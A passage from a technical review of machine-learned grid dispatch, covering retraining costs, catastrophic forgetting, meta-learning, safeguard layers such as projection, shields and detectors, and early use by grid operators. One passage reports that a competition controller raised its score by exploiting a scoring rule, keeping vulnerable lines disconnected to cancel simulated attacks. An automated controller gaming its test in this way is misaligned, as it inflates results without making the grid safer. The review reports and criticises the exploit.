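The operator then needs data from the new conditions. Measurements accumulate slowly and include few extreme conditions, so most of the data usually has to come from simulation. If the model learns by imitation, a conventional solver must also compute the right dispatch (the label) for every case. Reinforcement learning needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that matches the changed grid.

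Retraining can change the model's output even in conditions that have stayed the same. The operator therefore has to test the new version on old conditions as well as new ones and repeat the acceptance tests. Any formal proof about the old parameters no longer applies. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, recommend a similar procedure for learned corrections to an operator's simulation software. Before using an updated model, engineers should test it on recorded events that were not in its training data, compare it with the existing model and apply acceptance criteria, such as a maximum error.

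The last step is switching to the new policy, which can first run in open loop, like ERCOT's new dispatch system, while the old one stays in control. After the switch, the operator needs a fallback. A conventional optimiser is usually safer than the old policy, which is a poor fallback if the change that made it outdated is still in effect.

### An estimate of the computing cost

For imitation, labels usually take far more computing than training. A rough estimate is possible from Liu and colleagues' timings on the 118-bus AC grid, where feasibility recovery took 0.564 seconds per case. That figure includes a prediction and a power-flow calculation, so it only approximates the time for one AC-OPF solve. For 50,000 load cases:

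$$
50{,}000 \times 0.564\ \text{s} = 28{,}200\ \text{s} \approx 8\ \text{processor-hours}
$$

Repeating the calculation with each of the grid's 186 branches out of service in turn takes about 61 processor-days. The solves are independent, so 64 processors would finish in about a day.

The table extends this illustration to larger grids. The 300-bus row uses the benchmark's solve time for that grid. The last row describes an invented grid with 10,000 branches and assumes 30 seconds per solve, about as long as Ipopt took on the largest networks that Johnson and colleagues timed.

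| Grid | Time per solve | Processor time for 50,000 solves | Branches | Processor time for all single outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 0.56 s | 8 hours | 186 | 61 days |
| 300 buses | 1.55 s | 22 hours | 411 | 1 year |
| Invented large grid | 30 s | 17 days | 10,000 | 475 years |

The total rises so steeply because larger grids have more branches to remove and each solve takes longer. An operator would not need the full set, though, since one training set can contain many different outages. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues, 2026) used only 10,000 cases for a grid with 6,470 buses, removing up to two random branches in each. However, its model predicts power flow, which is easier to calculate than OPF, and 10,000 cases cover only some of the possible pairs of outages.

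Some training methods use no labels. Sanghi and colleagues tested one that trains on power mismatches, and the study of distribution networks described earlier used another for dispatch.

In reinforcement learning, the main computational burden is running the simulator rather than the solver. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (Alsheikhi, Farhadi and Zamanifar, 2026) replaced the simulator of a small test grid with a neural network trained on the grid's physical equations, and reports that this cut policy training time by about 50% with comparable performance. Substitutes trained only on simulator data could predict the next state accurately and still be unsuitable for training a policy.

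Such a substitute has to change whenever the grid does, which adds a step to the update. It can also make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. Alsheikhi and colleagues needed a separate classifier to recognise states in which the power-flow equations have no solution. It was right 99% of the time, but the other 1% may include the states that matter most for security. They limited this risk by checking the policy in the original simulator after every training update.

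### Whether computing or validation costs more

The retraining experiments described below took place in simulation and include no operator's figures for validation or staff time, so any cost comparison has to rest on assumptions. If a processor-hour costs five cents, labels for all outages on the 118-bus grid cost about €73, less than a day's pay for one engineer. On the invented large grid, they would cost about €208,000, a good reason to label only a sample of outages.

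Validation also takes calendar time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one dispatch in 1,000 breaks a limit, an operator would have to run the new policy for about 3,000 independent intervals without a violation, which is more than ten days of five-minute dispatches. Neighbouring intervals resemble each other, so the trial would have to be longer. Extra processors can speed up tests on recorded data but not a live trial, and recorded data cover only conditions that have already occurred.

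Meanwhile, the outdated policy may still be running. In the uncertain-demand example, its error after the shift was €420 an hour, or about €10,000 a day. On a modest-sized grid, detection, validation and delay therefore probably cost much more than computing.

These costs also determine how often retraining is worthwhile. Suppose each update costs *K* euros and the daily loss from an ageing policy grows by *a* euros every day. Retraining every *T* days then has an average daily cost of

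$$
\frac{K}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{a}}
$$

With *K* at €10,000 and *a* at €50, the best interval is 20 days. If validation made each update four times as expensive, the interval would double to 40 days. The formula applies only to gradual economic losses. A policy that has started to overload lines must be taken out of service at once.

### Catastrophic forgetting

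Retraining only on new data can ruin a model's performance on old data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters for every condition, and training changes them to reduce the error on the current data without accounting for any increase in error on other data.

In the two-generator grid, for example, the line can carry 80 MW on normal days and 70 MW on hot days, but the neural network's only input is demand. After training on normal days, the neural network sends 80 MW over the line when demand is 120 MW. After retraining only on hot days, it sends 70 MW at that demand whatever the weather, which wastes €300 an hour on normal days.

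The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old cases into the new training data. Replay alone would fail here because the network receives the same input on hot and normal days. With equal numbers of each, the network would minimize squared error by outputting 75 MW, which overloads the line on hot days and wastes €150 an hour on normal ones. The network also needs the line limit, or at least the temperature, as an input.

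Elastic weight consolidation is a second remedy. It adds a penalty to the training objective for changing parameters that were important for the old data:

$$
\lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{*})^2
$$

Here $\theta_j^{*}$ is the old value of parameter *j*, $\theta_j$ is its new value, and $F_j$ estimates how much the model's performance on the old data depends on that parameter. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

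Ezeakunne and colleagues tested both remedies together. They trained a power-flow model on 12 grids with 4 to 300 buses, then adapted it to a 1,354-bus grid. The table shows average errors as a percentage of the range of true values. The last two columns show the increase in error on the original 12 grids, in percentage points.

| Training on the new grid | Voltage error on the new grid | Increase in voltage error on old grids | Increase in active power error on old grids |
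|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.98% | – | – |
| New data only | 1.44% | 12.00 | 1,891.82 |
| New data with both remedies | 1.90% | 0.26 | 1.25 |

An increase of 1,892 points means that the average error was about 19 times the range of true values. The difference in scale between the grids probably explains such an extreme error. The slack generator's output varied over a range about 150 times as wide on the 1,354-bus grid as on the 14-bus grid, so a model adjusted to the large grid can give absurd results on a small one. A policy that stays on one grid would not normally face such a large change in scale.

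The two remedies removed nearly all of this damage but slightly increased the error on the new grid. The remaining increase of 0.26 points is still substantial compared with the average voltage error of 0.89% for a separate model that Ezeakunne and colleagues trained on all 13 grids at once. Adaptation was also less accurate than training a model only on the 1,354-bus grid with five times as many cases, which gave a voltage error of 0.54%.

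Replay is simpler for power flow than for dispatch. The voltages for given loads on an old grid stay correct, but the cheapest dispatch changes with fuel prices and limits. If an operator replays old dispatch decisions after such a change, the model learns outdated answers, so a solver may have to recompute the old labels. Some forgetting is desirable. A policy no longer has to perform well with a line in service once that line has closed for good, but it will have to handle winter conditions again next year.

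### Adapting with little new data

After a sudden change, an operator may have only a few examples to learn from. Few-shot adaptation starts from a trained model and adjusts it with a small amount of new data. Mukherjee and colleagues tried this on a simulated 68-bus grid. Their models correct an operator's simulation of how voltages, angles and frequencies swing in the seconds after a disturbance, but do not choose a dispatch.

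The researchers trained three types of neural network on 1,000 simulated disturbances, then changed the grid and retrained each network on 50 new disturbances. To limit forgetting, they kept the early layers fixed and replayed some of the original data. All three adapted networks corrected most of the simulation's error on the changed grid.

| Model | Overall error, original grid | Overall error, changed grid after adaptation |
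|---|---|---|
| Operator's simulation, uncorrected | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Neural differential equation | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Transformer | 0.009 | 0.023 |

The transformer was the most accurate model before the grid changed and the least accurate afterward. Adjusting only some of its layers at first failed to reproduce the new grid's oscillations, so the researchers had to add a small trainable component and recalibrate the transformer's representation of time. An operator who chose a model only by its accuracy on familiar data would have picked the hardest one to update. The published results cover only the changed grid, so they do not show whether the adapted networks could still handle the original one.

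A model that could run on an unfamiliar grid without any new data would avoid these problems, but current models fall well short of that. Before adaptation, the 12-grid model's voltage predictions for the 1,354-bus grid were worse than predicting the average. Sanghi and colleagues' best methods, described earlier, also left larger mismatches on the unseen 500-bus grid than training on that grid did, both on average and at the worst bus. They consider generating training data for large grids prohibitively demanding, so they propose few-shot adaptation as a compromise between full retraining and none.

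### Learning a starting point

Meta-learning trains on many related tasks to find initial parameters from which a policy can learn a new task quickly. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026) applied it to the load restoration problem described earlier, again with 15 loads on an isolated 13-bus network.

They created 60 versions of the task with different demand at each load and used 32 of them for meta-training. On each task, the algorithm makes randomly altered copies of the policy, runs them in the simulator and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored best. It then moves the shared starting point part of the way towards the result:

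$$
\phi_{m+1} = \phi_m + \frac{1}{m}\left(\hat{\phi}_m - \phi_m\right)
$$

In this formula, $\phi_m$ is the starting point for task *m* and $\hat{\phi}_m$ is the best policy found on that task. Later tasks move the starting point less, so it stabilizes as training continues.

On new tasks, the meta-trained policy needed 2 to 4 adaptation episodes, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each update involves several altered copies of the policy, so the number of simulator runs may be considerably higher than the number of episodes. Training took about 25 minutes per task, so the 32 preparatory tasks would take roughly 13 hours. On a 123-bus network, training took about 30 minutes per task. That small increase is weak evidence of how training time scales, because the larger test had only 20 loads and six power sources to control, compared with 15 and four in the smaller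 test.

The starting point led to worse initial performance than ordinary training on one of the six test tasks in ul Abdeen and colleagues' table, although they write that it gave an initial advantage on all of them. An operator would therefore still need to test an adapted policy before relying on it.

The adapted policy did better than MPC on average over 15 scenarios with imperfect forecasts. The comparison also included MAML, an older meta-learning method, and a policy that started from the parameters for another task.

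| Controller | Average outage per load | Load restored | Time to restore 90% of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed meta-learning | 135 minutes | 96% | 305 minutes |
| MPC | 185 minutes | 82% | not reached |
| Start from another task's policy | 230 minutes | 68% | not reached |
| MAML | 204 minutes | 44% | not reached |

As in the earlier restoration study, MPC used a linear approximation of the network while the policies used a fuller simulator, so part of the policies' advantage may come from the better physical model. A separate test, which used the same learning algorithm without meta-learning, suggests that forecast errors also mattered. With perfect forecasts, MPC scored 19.98 and a policy with two hours of forecasts scored 18.95. At 5% forecast error they were almost equal, and at 25% MPC had fallen to 12.86 and the policy to 16.64. MPC used the linear approximation at every error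 level, so the approximation alone cannot explain why it lost its lead.

The tasks differed in demand but had the same network layout, so the study provides evidence about adapting to new loads but not to switched lines. MPC needed no adaptation episodes because it takes the new loads as input data.

Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh (2026) used meta-learning to train policies for batteries in buildings in *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems*. They grouped buildings by consumption pattern, left one group out of training and tested on buildings from that group. A meta-trained policy reached a set level of reward after about 70,000 simulated steps. A policy trained beforehand on a single consumption profile took about 250,000 steps, and one trained from scratch took about 400,000.

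Meta-training took far more computation than adaptation. It covered 600 batches of three tasks, with 100,000 steps per task, or 180 million steps in all. Adapting to a new building takes about 330,000 fewer steps than training from scratch, so meta-training reduces total computation only after about 545 buildings. That could suit a company with thousands of batteries. An operator with a single grid would benefit mainly from doing most of the work before a change occurs.

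Even 70,000 steps are too many for real equipment, where they would take eight months at one decision every five minutes, so adaptation still depends on a simulator that matches the new conditions. Zangato and colleagues also tried a larger, transformer-based component. It improved final performance but adapted no faster than the policy pretrained on one profile. As in the 68-bus experiment, the best-performing model was not the easiest to adapt.

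### The upkeep of an optimiser

A conventional optimiser avoids most of these steps because it takes a new limit as input data. It needs no training, and its behaviour under other limits stays the same.

This advantage depends on correct data. If nobody enters the hot day's lower limit in the two-generator example, the optimiser keeps sending 80 MW, just as a frozen network would. The optimiser's probabilities can also go out of date, as in the uncertain-demand example, and so can its forecasting models, many of which are neural networks that also need retraining.

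Operators' physical models need maintenance too. Mukherjee and colleagues note that operators rely on validated models of their equipment and update them periodically, but that drifting parameters and manufacturers' undisclosed control software can still make simulations differ from the real grid. They cite oscillation events reported by NERC that simulations did not necessarily reproduce. These models describe fast dynamics and are not used for five-minute dispatch, but a dispatch model can just as easily contain a wrong line rating or generator cost.

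A changed line limit is easier to check than a retrained model. An engineer can compare the new limit with the equipment's rating and reverse the change if it is wrong. Retraining can change thousands of parameters at once, none of which has a physical meaning that an engineer could check, so engineers can evaluate the update only by testing the model's behaviour.

A hybrid controller can make retraining less urgent. If projection keeps an outdated network's dispatch within the new limits, as in ML-OPF-Bench's heavy-loading test for DC-OPF, retraining would mainly save money, so the operator could take more time to validate the new version.

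## Tests of safeguards that correct or replace a learned decision

A safeguard layer is a check outside the learned model that blocks, corrects or replaces the model's decision before it reaches the grid. One example is projection, which kept an outdated network within new limits in ML-OPF-Bench. Each safeguard needs its own information about the grid and protects only against problems that this information covers.

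| Safeguard | What it does | What it must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Removes impossible actions before the policy chooses | The limits of each device | The harm depends on flows elsewhere in the network |
| Projection | Replaces an infeasible action with the nearest feasible one | Every enforced limit, as an equation | No feasible action exists, or the equations oversimplify the physics |
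| Power-flow correction | Calculates the resulting flows and adjusts the dispatch | The full network model and current loads | The calculation does not converge, or time runs out |
| Runtime shield | Simulates an action and vetoes it if the result is risky | A simulator and a safe default action | The default is also unsafe, or the harm comes later |
| Detector | Flags inputs unlike the training data | Familiar examples and a threshold | It misses harmful states or raises false alarms |
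| Fallback | Hands control to an optimiser or operator | Everything the replacement needs to decide | It takes over too late or has no solution either |

Masks work well for limits that involve only one device, such as the limits on the New York battery's charge. Whether an action overloads a line depends on every other generator and load, so a mask for line limits would need a power-flow calculation for each possible action.

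Projection can handle such limits, but it can interfere with reinforcement learning. In the two-generator grid, requests for 84, 100 and 120 MW from unit A all become 80 MW and earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn which request was closest to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and find that it does more harm when the training algorithm differentiates through the projection than when the algorithm treats the projection as part of the environment. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

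Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe actions form a convex set with at least one member. The feasible set of AC-OPF is not convex, so a projection of this kind has to work with a simplified set. Some safety layers also assume that an action breaks at most one limit at a time, which gives a quick formula for the correction. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that this assumption may not hold in complex systems. A heat wave that lowers the capacity of many lines at once is one exception.

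### Correcting a dispatch with power-flow calculations

Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, tested a filter that works with any model that predicts generator settings. It has five steps:

1. The model predicts power and voltage settings for the generators. The filter clips any setting outside its allowed range.
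2. A power-flow calculation finds the voltages, line currents and generator outputs that these settings would produce with the actual loads.
3. If every limit holds, within a small tolerance, the filter releases the dispatch.
4. Otherwise, it combines the violations into a single score, ψ, the square root of the sum of their squares. It then calculates the gradient of ψ, which gives the effect of a small change in each setting.
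5. It moves the settings against the gradient, clips them again and returns to step 2. It gives up after 40 power-flow calculations, or earlier if one does not converge.

Apart from a scaling that makes megawatts and voltages comparable, the update to the settings *u* is

$$
u_{\text{new}} = u - \frac{\psi}{\lVert \nabla \psi \rVert^2}\,\nabla \psi
$$

If ψ changed linearly with the settings, one step would bring it exactly to zero. In the two-generator grid, a setting of 84 MW for unit A gives a ψ of 4, which falls by 1 for every megawatt removed. The filter therefore removes 4 MW from unit A, and unit B supplies it instead. AC flows are not linear, so a real correction may take several steps.

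Afrin and Ardakanian tested three existing models, DeepOPF, PINN and FSNet, on a 14-bus grid. The training data varied each load by at most 10% from its usual value. The tests used 1,000 cases from the same range and 1,000 from each of four shifted scenarios. The table gives the share of feasible dispatches.

| Scenario | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet | Each model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
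| Familiar loads | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Geographic shift in load | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% | 100% |

The correction raised DeepOPF's average time per case from 33 to 70 milliseconds and PINN's from 29 to 68. FSNet took 64 milliseconds with or without it. FSNet runs a search for a feasible solution after each prediction, which probably explains its high feasibility and its longer time without the correction. A conventional solver took 220 milliseconds, about three times as long as the corrected models. This speed advantage is modest on such a small grid, and a faster solver might remove it.

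The filter does not take cost into account. It stops at the first feasible dispatch it finds and leaves a feasible prediction unchanged, however expensive. In the two-generator example, 60 MW from each unit would pass the check but cost €600 an hour more than necessary. In the tests, the corrected dispatches cost on average 4% (DeepOPF), 1% (PINN) and 10% (FSNet) more than the cheapest dispatch from five solver runs with different starting points. Dispatches from a single solver run, the conventional baseline, cost 13% more by the same measure, so the solver often stopped at a poor local optimum.

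The perfect feasibility scores come from one small grid with a fixed layout. The conventional solver also found a feasible dispatch in every test case, so the experiment does not show what happens when none exists. Afrin and Ardakanian do not guarantee that the search will succeed within 40 calculations, and they leave a fallback for failed cases to future work.

### Whether the speed advantage survives

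A safeguard that solves the whole optimisation problem every time removes the reason for using a fast model. Feasibility recovery in ML-OPF-Bench did exactly that. The usual reply is that the safeguard needs to run only when a check fails. If prediction and checking take time *m*, a repair takes time *r*, and a share *q* of cases need one, the average time per decision is

$$
m + q\,r
$$

In Afrin and Ardakanian's timings for DeepOPF, *m* is about 33 milliseconds. If each repair were a full solver run of 220 milliseconds, the average time per case would be less than the solver's as long as fewer than 85% of cases needed repair. But each repaired case would take 253 milliseconds, longer than using the solver from the start.

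When dispatch has a fixed deadline, the slowest decision matters more than the average one. Failures also tend to occur together. In the extreme-weather scenario, DeepOPF and PINN failed in all 1,000 cases. An operator would therefore need enough computing capacity to run the solver in every interval of a heat wave, even if that capacity sat idle for most of the year.

The reply is stronger when a repair is much easier than a full optimisation. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a repair on local networks with 13 to 8,500 nodes. The repair runs only if the violations exceed a threshold. Each round replaces the network limits with a linear approximation around the current dispatch, finds a small change that reduces the largest violation, and recalculates the voltages.

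On the two largest networks, the model with repair was 780 and 1,121 times as fast as Ipopt. The experiments used a high-end GPU as well as a CPU, so hardware may account for part of the difference. A related method that repairs every prediction took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as the model on most of the networks, so it would still be hundreds of times as fast as Ipopt on the largest ones. When no feasible dispatch existed, both methods ran the repair every time and were about equally fast.

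The repair also remained effective under distribution shift. As the researchers added more noise to the loads and solar output, violations rose steadily without the repair but hardly changed with it, and the average cost gap stayed below 1%. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues prove that each round reduces the largest violation as long as the method can still find a change to make. They assume a known bound on the error of the linear approximation and do not prove that the violation reaches zero, so a repair could stall at an infeasible dispatch.

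A controller may be fast enough for ordinary five-minute decisions without learning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned decision rule that was entered in a 2026 competition on a 118-bus grid. The controller uses optimisation and a library of switching actions to propose candidates, then simulates their effects over the next ten minutes. It kept the grid running for a full week in 189 of 208 final test scenarios. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

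The researchers also tried learned components for proposing actions, ranking them and choosing them directly. None brought a detectable improvement, although other models might do better.

### Runtime shields

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a controller that combines a learned high-level policy with a shield that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. At each step, the policy can disconnect one line or do nothing. If the simulation shows any line above 98% of its capacity, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing.

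Malik trained the policies on a 14-bus grid and tested them there with forced line outages, then on a larger grid without retraining. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Controller | Steps survived with outages, 14 buses | Average peak loading | Steps survived, larger grid | Average peak loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 121% | 200 | 88% |
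| Shield without hierarchy | 158 | 114% | 200 | 91% |
| Hierarchy without shield | – | – | 200 | 98% |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 85% | 200 | 87% |

The full controller also survived for an average of 190 steps on another unfamiliar grid. The results on the larger grid do not support Malik's conclusion that both hierarchy and shield are necessary. All four controllers survived every step there, and the ordinary policy's peak loading was almost the same as the full controller's. The episodes may have been easy, but Malik does not report how a controller that always did nothing would have performed on them. At five minutes per step, 200 steps is less than 17 hours.

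There are other reasons for caution. The paper gives the larger grid 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. It also contains a leftover instruction to replace two of its figures.

The outage test does show a weakness of this type of shield. With the shield but no hierarchy, peak loading still averaged 114%, because vetoing an action does not relieve an existing overload. A veto can even prevent relief. If a line is at 120% of its capacity and the policy proposes an action that would bring it down to 105%, the shield rejects the action because 105% is still above the threshold, and the line stays at 120%.

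Krame Kadurha and colleagues avoid this problem in their dispatch step by comparing the simulated result of a proposal with that of doing nothing. Their experiments are also better evidence for the value of simulated checks, because the team removed one component at a time and reran the controller on the same 764 scenarios.

| Controller | Scenarios completed out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
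| Without the 40-minute safety check | 688 |
| Without the existing DC optimiser | 631 |
| Do nothing | 152 |
| Existing DC optimiser alone | 70 |

On its own, the DC optimiser did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it proposed infeasible changes in generation. Inside the full controller, where a simulation checked its proposals first, it helped complete 75 more scenarios, so conventional optimisers can need safeguards too. The 40-minute check helped because some actions look safe over ten minutes but lead to a collapse later. Neither simulation includes unannounced outages, so passing them does not establish N-1 security.

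Part of the controller's success came from a rule of the competition. Simulated attacks disconnect lines in each region, but the software cancels an attack if one of the region's vulnerable lines is already out of service. The controller exploited this rule by keeping such lines disconnected, which reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. In a real storm, disconnecting these lines would not prevent others from failing, and it would leave the grid with less spare capacity.

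Survival is also a weaker measure than feasibility at the lowest cost. The same controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios in the competition's validation phase and 189 in the final phase, yet its score, which includes operating costs and the use of renewable energy, fell from 72.9 to 64.4. The researchers have not identified the cause.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A detector tries to recognise when a policy is likely to be unreliable, without first calculating the consequences of its decision. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, uses disagreement between neural networks as the warning sign. Several networks each predict the distribution of future rewards if the policy's action goes ahead. In familiar states they should mostly agree because they trained on similar cases. The score is

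$$
\mathrm{EU} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} W_2(P_b, P_\star)^2
$$

where $P_1$ to $P_B$ are the predicted distributions, $P_\star$ is their average and $W_2$ measures the distance between two distributions.

Zhang tested the detector on a simulated local network with 907 buses. The unfamiliar conditions included load surges, solar failures, false sensor readings and household demand recorded in London. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar episodes, the best version of the detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of familiar ones. A much simpler method, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, wrongly flagged 5.95%.

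Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar states are rare. If the same rates applied to five-minute intervals and 1% of them were unfamiliar, 10,000 intervals would produce 95 correct alarms, 5 misses and about 574 false alarms. That is more than 16 false alarms a day, which an automatic solver could handle easily but a human operator might start to ignore.

The disagreement score identified which unfamiliar episodes were harmful much better than the simple methods did. Its rank correlation with the policy's loss of reward was 0.61, while theirs were slightly negative. Its correlation with the cost of broken limits was 0.46, compared with at most 0.11 for the simple methods. An unusual state can be harmless, so a detector that measures only novelty may hand over control in the wrong cases.

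Zhang then used the score to decide when a conventional optimiser should take over. Zhang set the threshold using a separate set of states in which the policy performed badly. When the detector was allowed to miss 10% of these states, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the policy's excess cost from broken limits. With a 20% miss rate, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. The optimiser therefore took over in most episodes, at least in these difficult tests. The miss rates apply only to the states used to set the threshold and could be higher for a new kind of disturbance.

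A detector can also miss a change that does not appear in its input. On the hot day in the two-generator example, a detector that receives only demand has nothing unusual to flag.

### Handing over control in time

A large correction can be a warning sign. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) tested home energy controllers with a projection layer that switched to a preset safe policy if the requested action was too far from the feasible set. Because charging the electric car at full power under that policy could have tripped the main circuit breaker, the system ran the projection again to find the highest safe charging power.

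*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes a similar design for frequency control. A linear calculation first predicts whether a proposed action would overload a line. A simulation then checks whether frequency would fall far enough to trigger automatic disconnection of customers. If either check fails, conventional automatic generation control takes over. According to the paper, this keeps worst-case performance no worse than current industry standards. That holds only if the checks catch every harmful action and the conventional controller can recover from the grid's condition when it takes over.

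A safeguard cannot always make up for a learned controller's earlier decision. In the earlier ramping example, a controller that used only current demand left the system 10 MW short five minutes later. Its dispatch broke no limits in the interval when it was made, so a check of that interval alone would have accepted it. An optimiser that took over five minutes later could not make up the shortfall.

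A safeguard can prevent this by accepting only actions after which the system can still be kept safe. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, did so for a simulated house with solar panels, two batteries and a grid connection. The batteries always had to hold enough energy for the house to run for an hour without the grid. The researchers started with the allowed charge levels at the end of that hour and worked backwards minute by minute, keeping only levels from which the batteries could meet the expected demand. The safeguard then projected each action of the learned policy so that the next charge level stayed within this safe set.

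| Controller | Largest shortfall below the safe charge | Relative daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with the safeguard | 0.00 kWh | 107 |
| Trained with the safeguard, used without it | 0.40 kWh | 106 |
| Trained with a penalty instead | 0.67 kWh | 100 |

Over 50 simulated days, the safeguard kept the charge within the safe set apart from rounding errors. The calculation took at most 0.23 seconds per one-minute step. Holding a reserve raised costs by about 7%; N-1 security also raises costs on larger grids. Eichelbeck and colleagues measured only whether the charge stayed within the calculated set and did not report simulated outages. Their model also leaves out line losses, reactive power and the power-flow equations, so the method would have to be extended considerably before it could protect a transmission grid.

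If no safe dispatch remains, the fallback has to limit the damage. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting out the sequence of fallback actions in advance, from conservative redispatch to automatic protection and, as a last resort, controlled disconnection of customers. A human operator can take part but has little time to work out what went wrong.

### When the safeguard has the wrong grid model

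A safeguard that works from wrong data can approve a dangerous dispatch. If nobody enters the hot day's lower limit, a projection still allows 80 MW, which overloads the line. Handing over to a conventional optimiser does not help if it uses the same outdated limit. A limit that is too low would make the safeguard reject safe actions and hand over control unnecessarily.

Small errors matter too, because a projection usually moves an infeasible request exactly to the limit. If the projection uses a limit of 80 MW but the true limit is 78 MW, every dispatch it moves to the limit overloads the line by 2 MW. Keeping the flow at 76 MW would avoid this but would cost an extra €120 an hour.

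Afrin and Ardakanian used the same network model to correct the dispatches and to evaluate the results, so their tests could not reveal such errors. Malik's shield also relied on the simulator's own predictions. In both cases, the safeguard had a more accurate model than it would have on a real grid.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues accidentally tested their controller with outdated sensitivity factors, which estimate how a change in generation or the loss of a line affects flows elsewhere. A software problem on the competition's platform kept these factors at their values for the original network layout, even after lines had switched. The controller still completed 91% of the final scenarios, compared with 92% in local tests with up-to-date factors. The scenarios were different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the error. The later simulation of most proposed actions probably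 prevented some of the harm.

Their dispatch calculation also starts from measured flows and uses the model only to predict how an action will change them. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* does the same in its line check. This limits the effect of model errors when the changes are small and the measurements are correct.

Eichelbeck and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which the safeguard can use a simple model as long as it covers everything the real system might do. For example, the model could use a range of possible line capacities instead of one value. A wider range makes the guarantee more dependable but also rules out more safe actions, which raises the cost of dispatch.

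Operators can look for model errors by comparing the flows the safeguard predicted with those they measure after each dispatch. A persistent difference may mean the model has the wrong status or electrical properties for a line. A wrong capacity limit is harder to find this way, because it does not affect the flow until the line trips.

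## Evidence from grid control rooms

Most of the simulations described so far gave the controller accurate measurements and a correct model of the grid. In a control room, neither is guaranteed, and staff also have to understand and maintain the controller. Results from control rooms would therefore be strong evidence about learned controllers, but few exist. As of late 2026, grid operators use learned models mainly for forecasting, and several are developing advisory tools. There seems to be no published case of a learned controller dispatching a whole transmission system in closed loop.

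| Where | Task | Role | Learned model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, Texas | Predict battery charge and flexible demand | Forecasting | Yes | In use |
| PJM, eastern US | Predict power exchange with neighbouring grids | Forecasting | Yes | Stopped before use |
| TenneT, Netherlands | Propose switching plans for the next day | Advice | No | First version in use |
| RTE and TenneT, in AI4REALNET | Propose actions against overloads | Advice | Yes | Tested in simulation |
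| Jiangsu, China | Regulate voltage and reduce losses | Control, perhaps only as advice | Yes | Prototype in a control centre |
| New England, US | Correct voltages after line outages | Control | Yes | Simulated on the operator's grid model |

### Forecasting in Texas

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two learned forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of seven models, and a recurrent neural network produces an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use the tools to analyse problems in the market, so a bad forecast can mislead an analyst but does not by itself change a generator's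 output.

ERCOT is also developing a tool to find the causes of abnormal prices. Most of these prices came from wrong input data to its dispatch optimiser, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. This is good evidence that a conventional optimiser can run on bad data for a long time, and a learned controller or a safeguard could do the same.

The white paper lists anomaly detection among the techniques ERCOT has already deployed, but according to its detailed description, the system in use follows fixed rules and the learned system is unfinished. Lists of AI applications in the power industry can therefore make adoption look more advanced than it is.

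ERCOT lists security-constrained OPF only as a possible future use for learned models. The present calculation is so slow that ERCOT must limit how many situations it studies in real time, and learned models might let it study more. Researchers make the same argument for speed, but ERCOT calls its assessment preliminary. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what models do. Other barriers include incomplete and scattered data, the need to keep tuning models as the grid changes, and staff trained mostly in power systems.

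### Projects that PJM stopped

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually frank account of unsuccessful trials. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In 2019 it set up a team of volunteers to try machine learning alongside their normal work.

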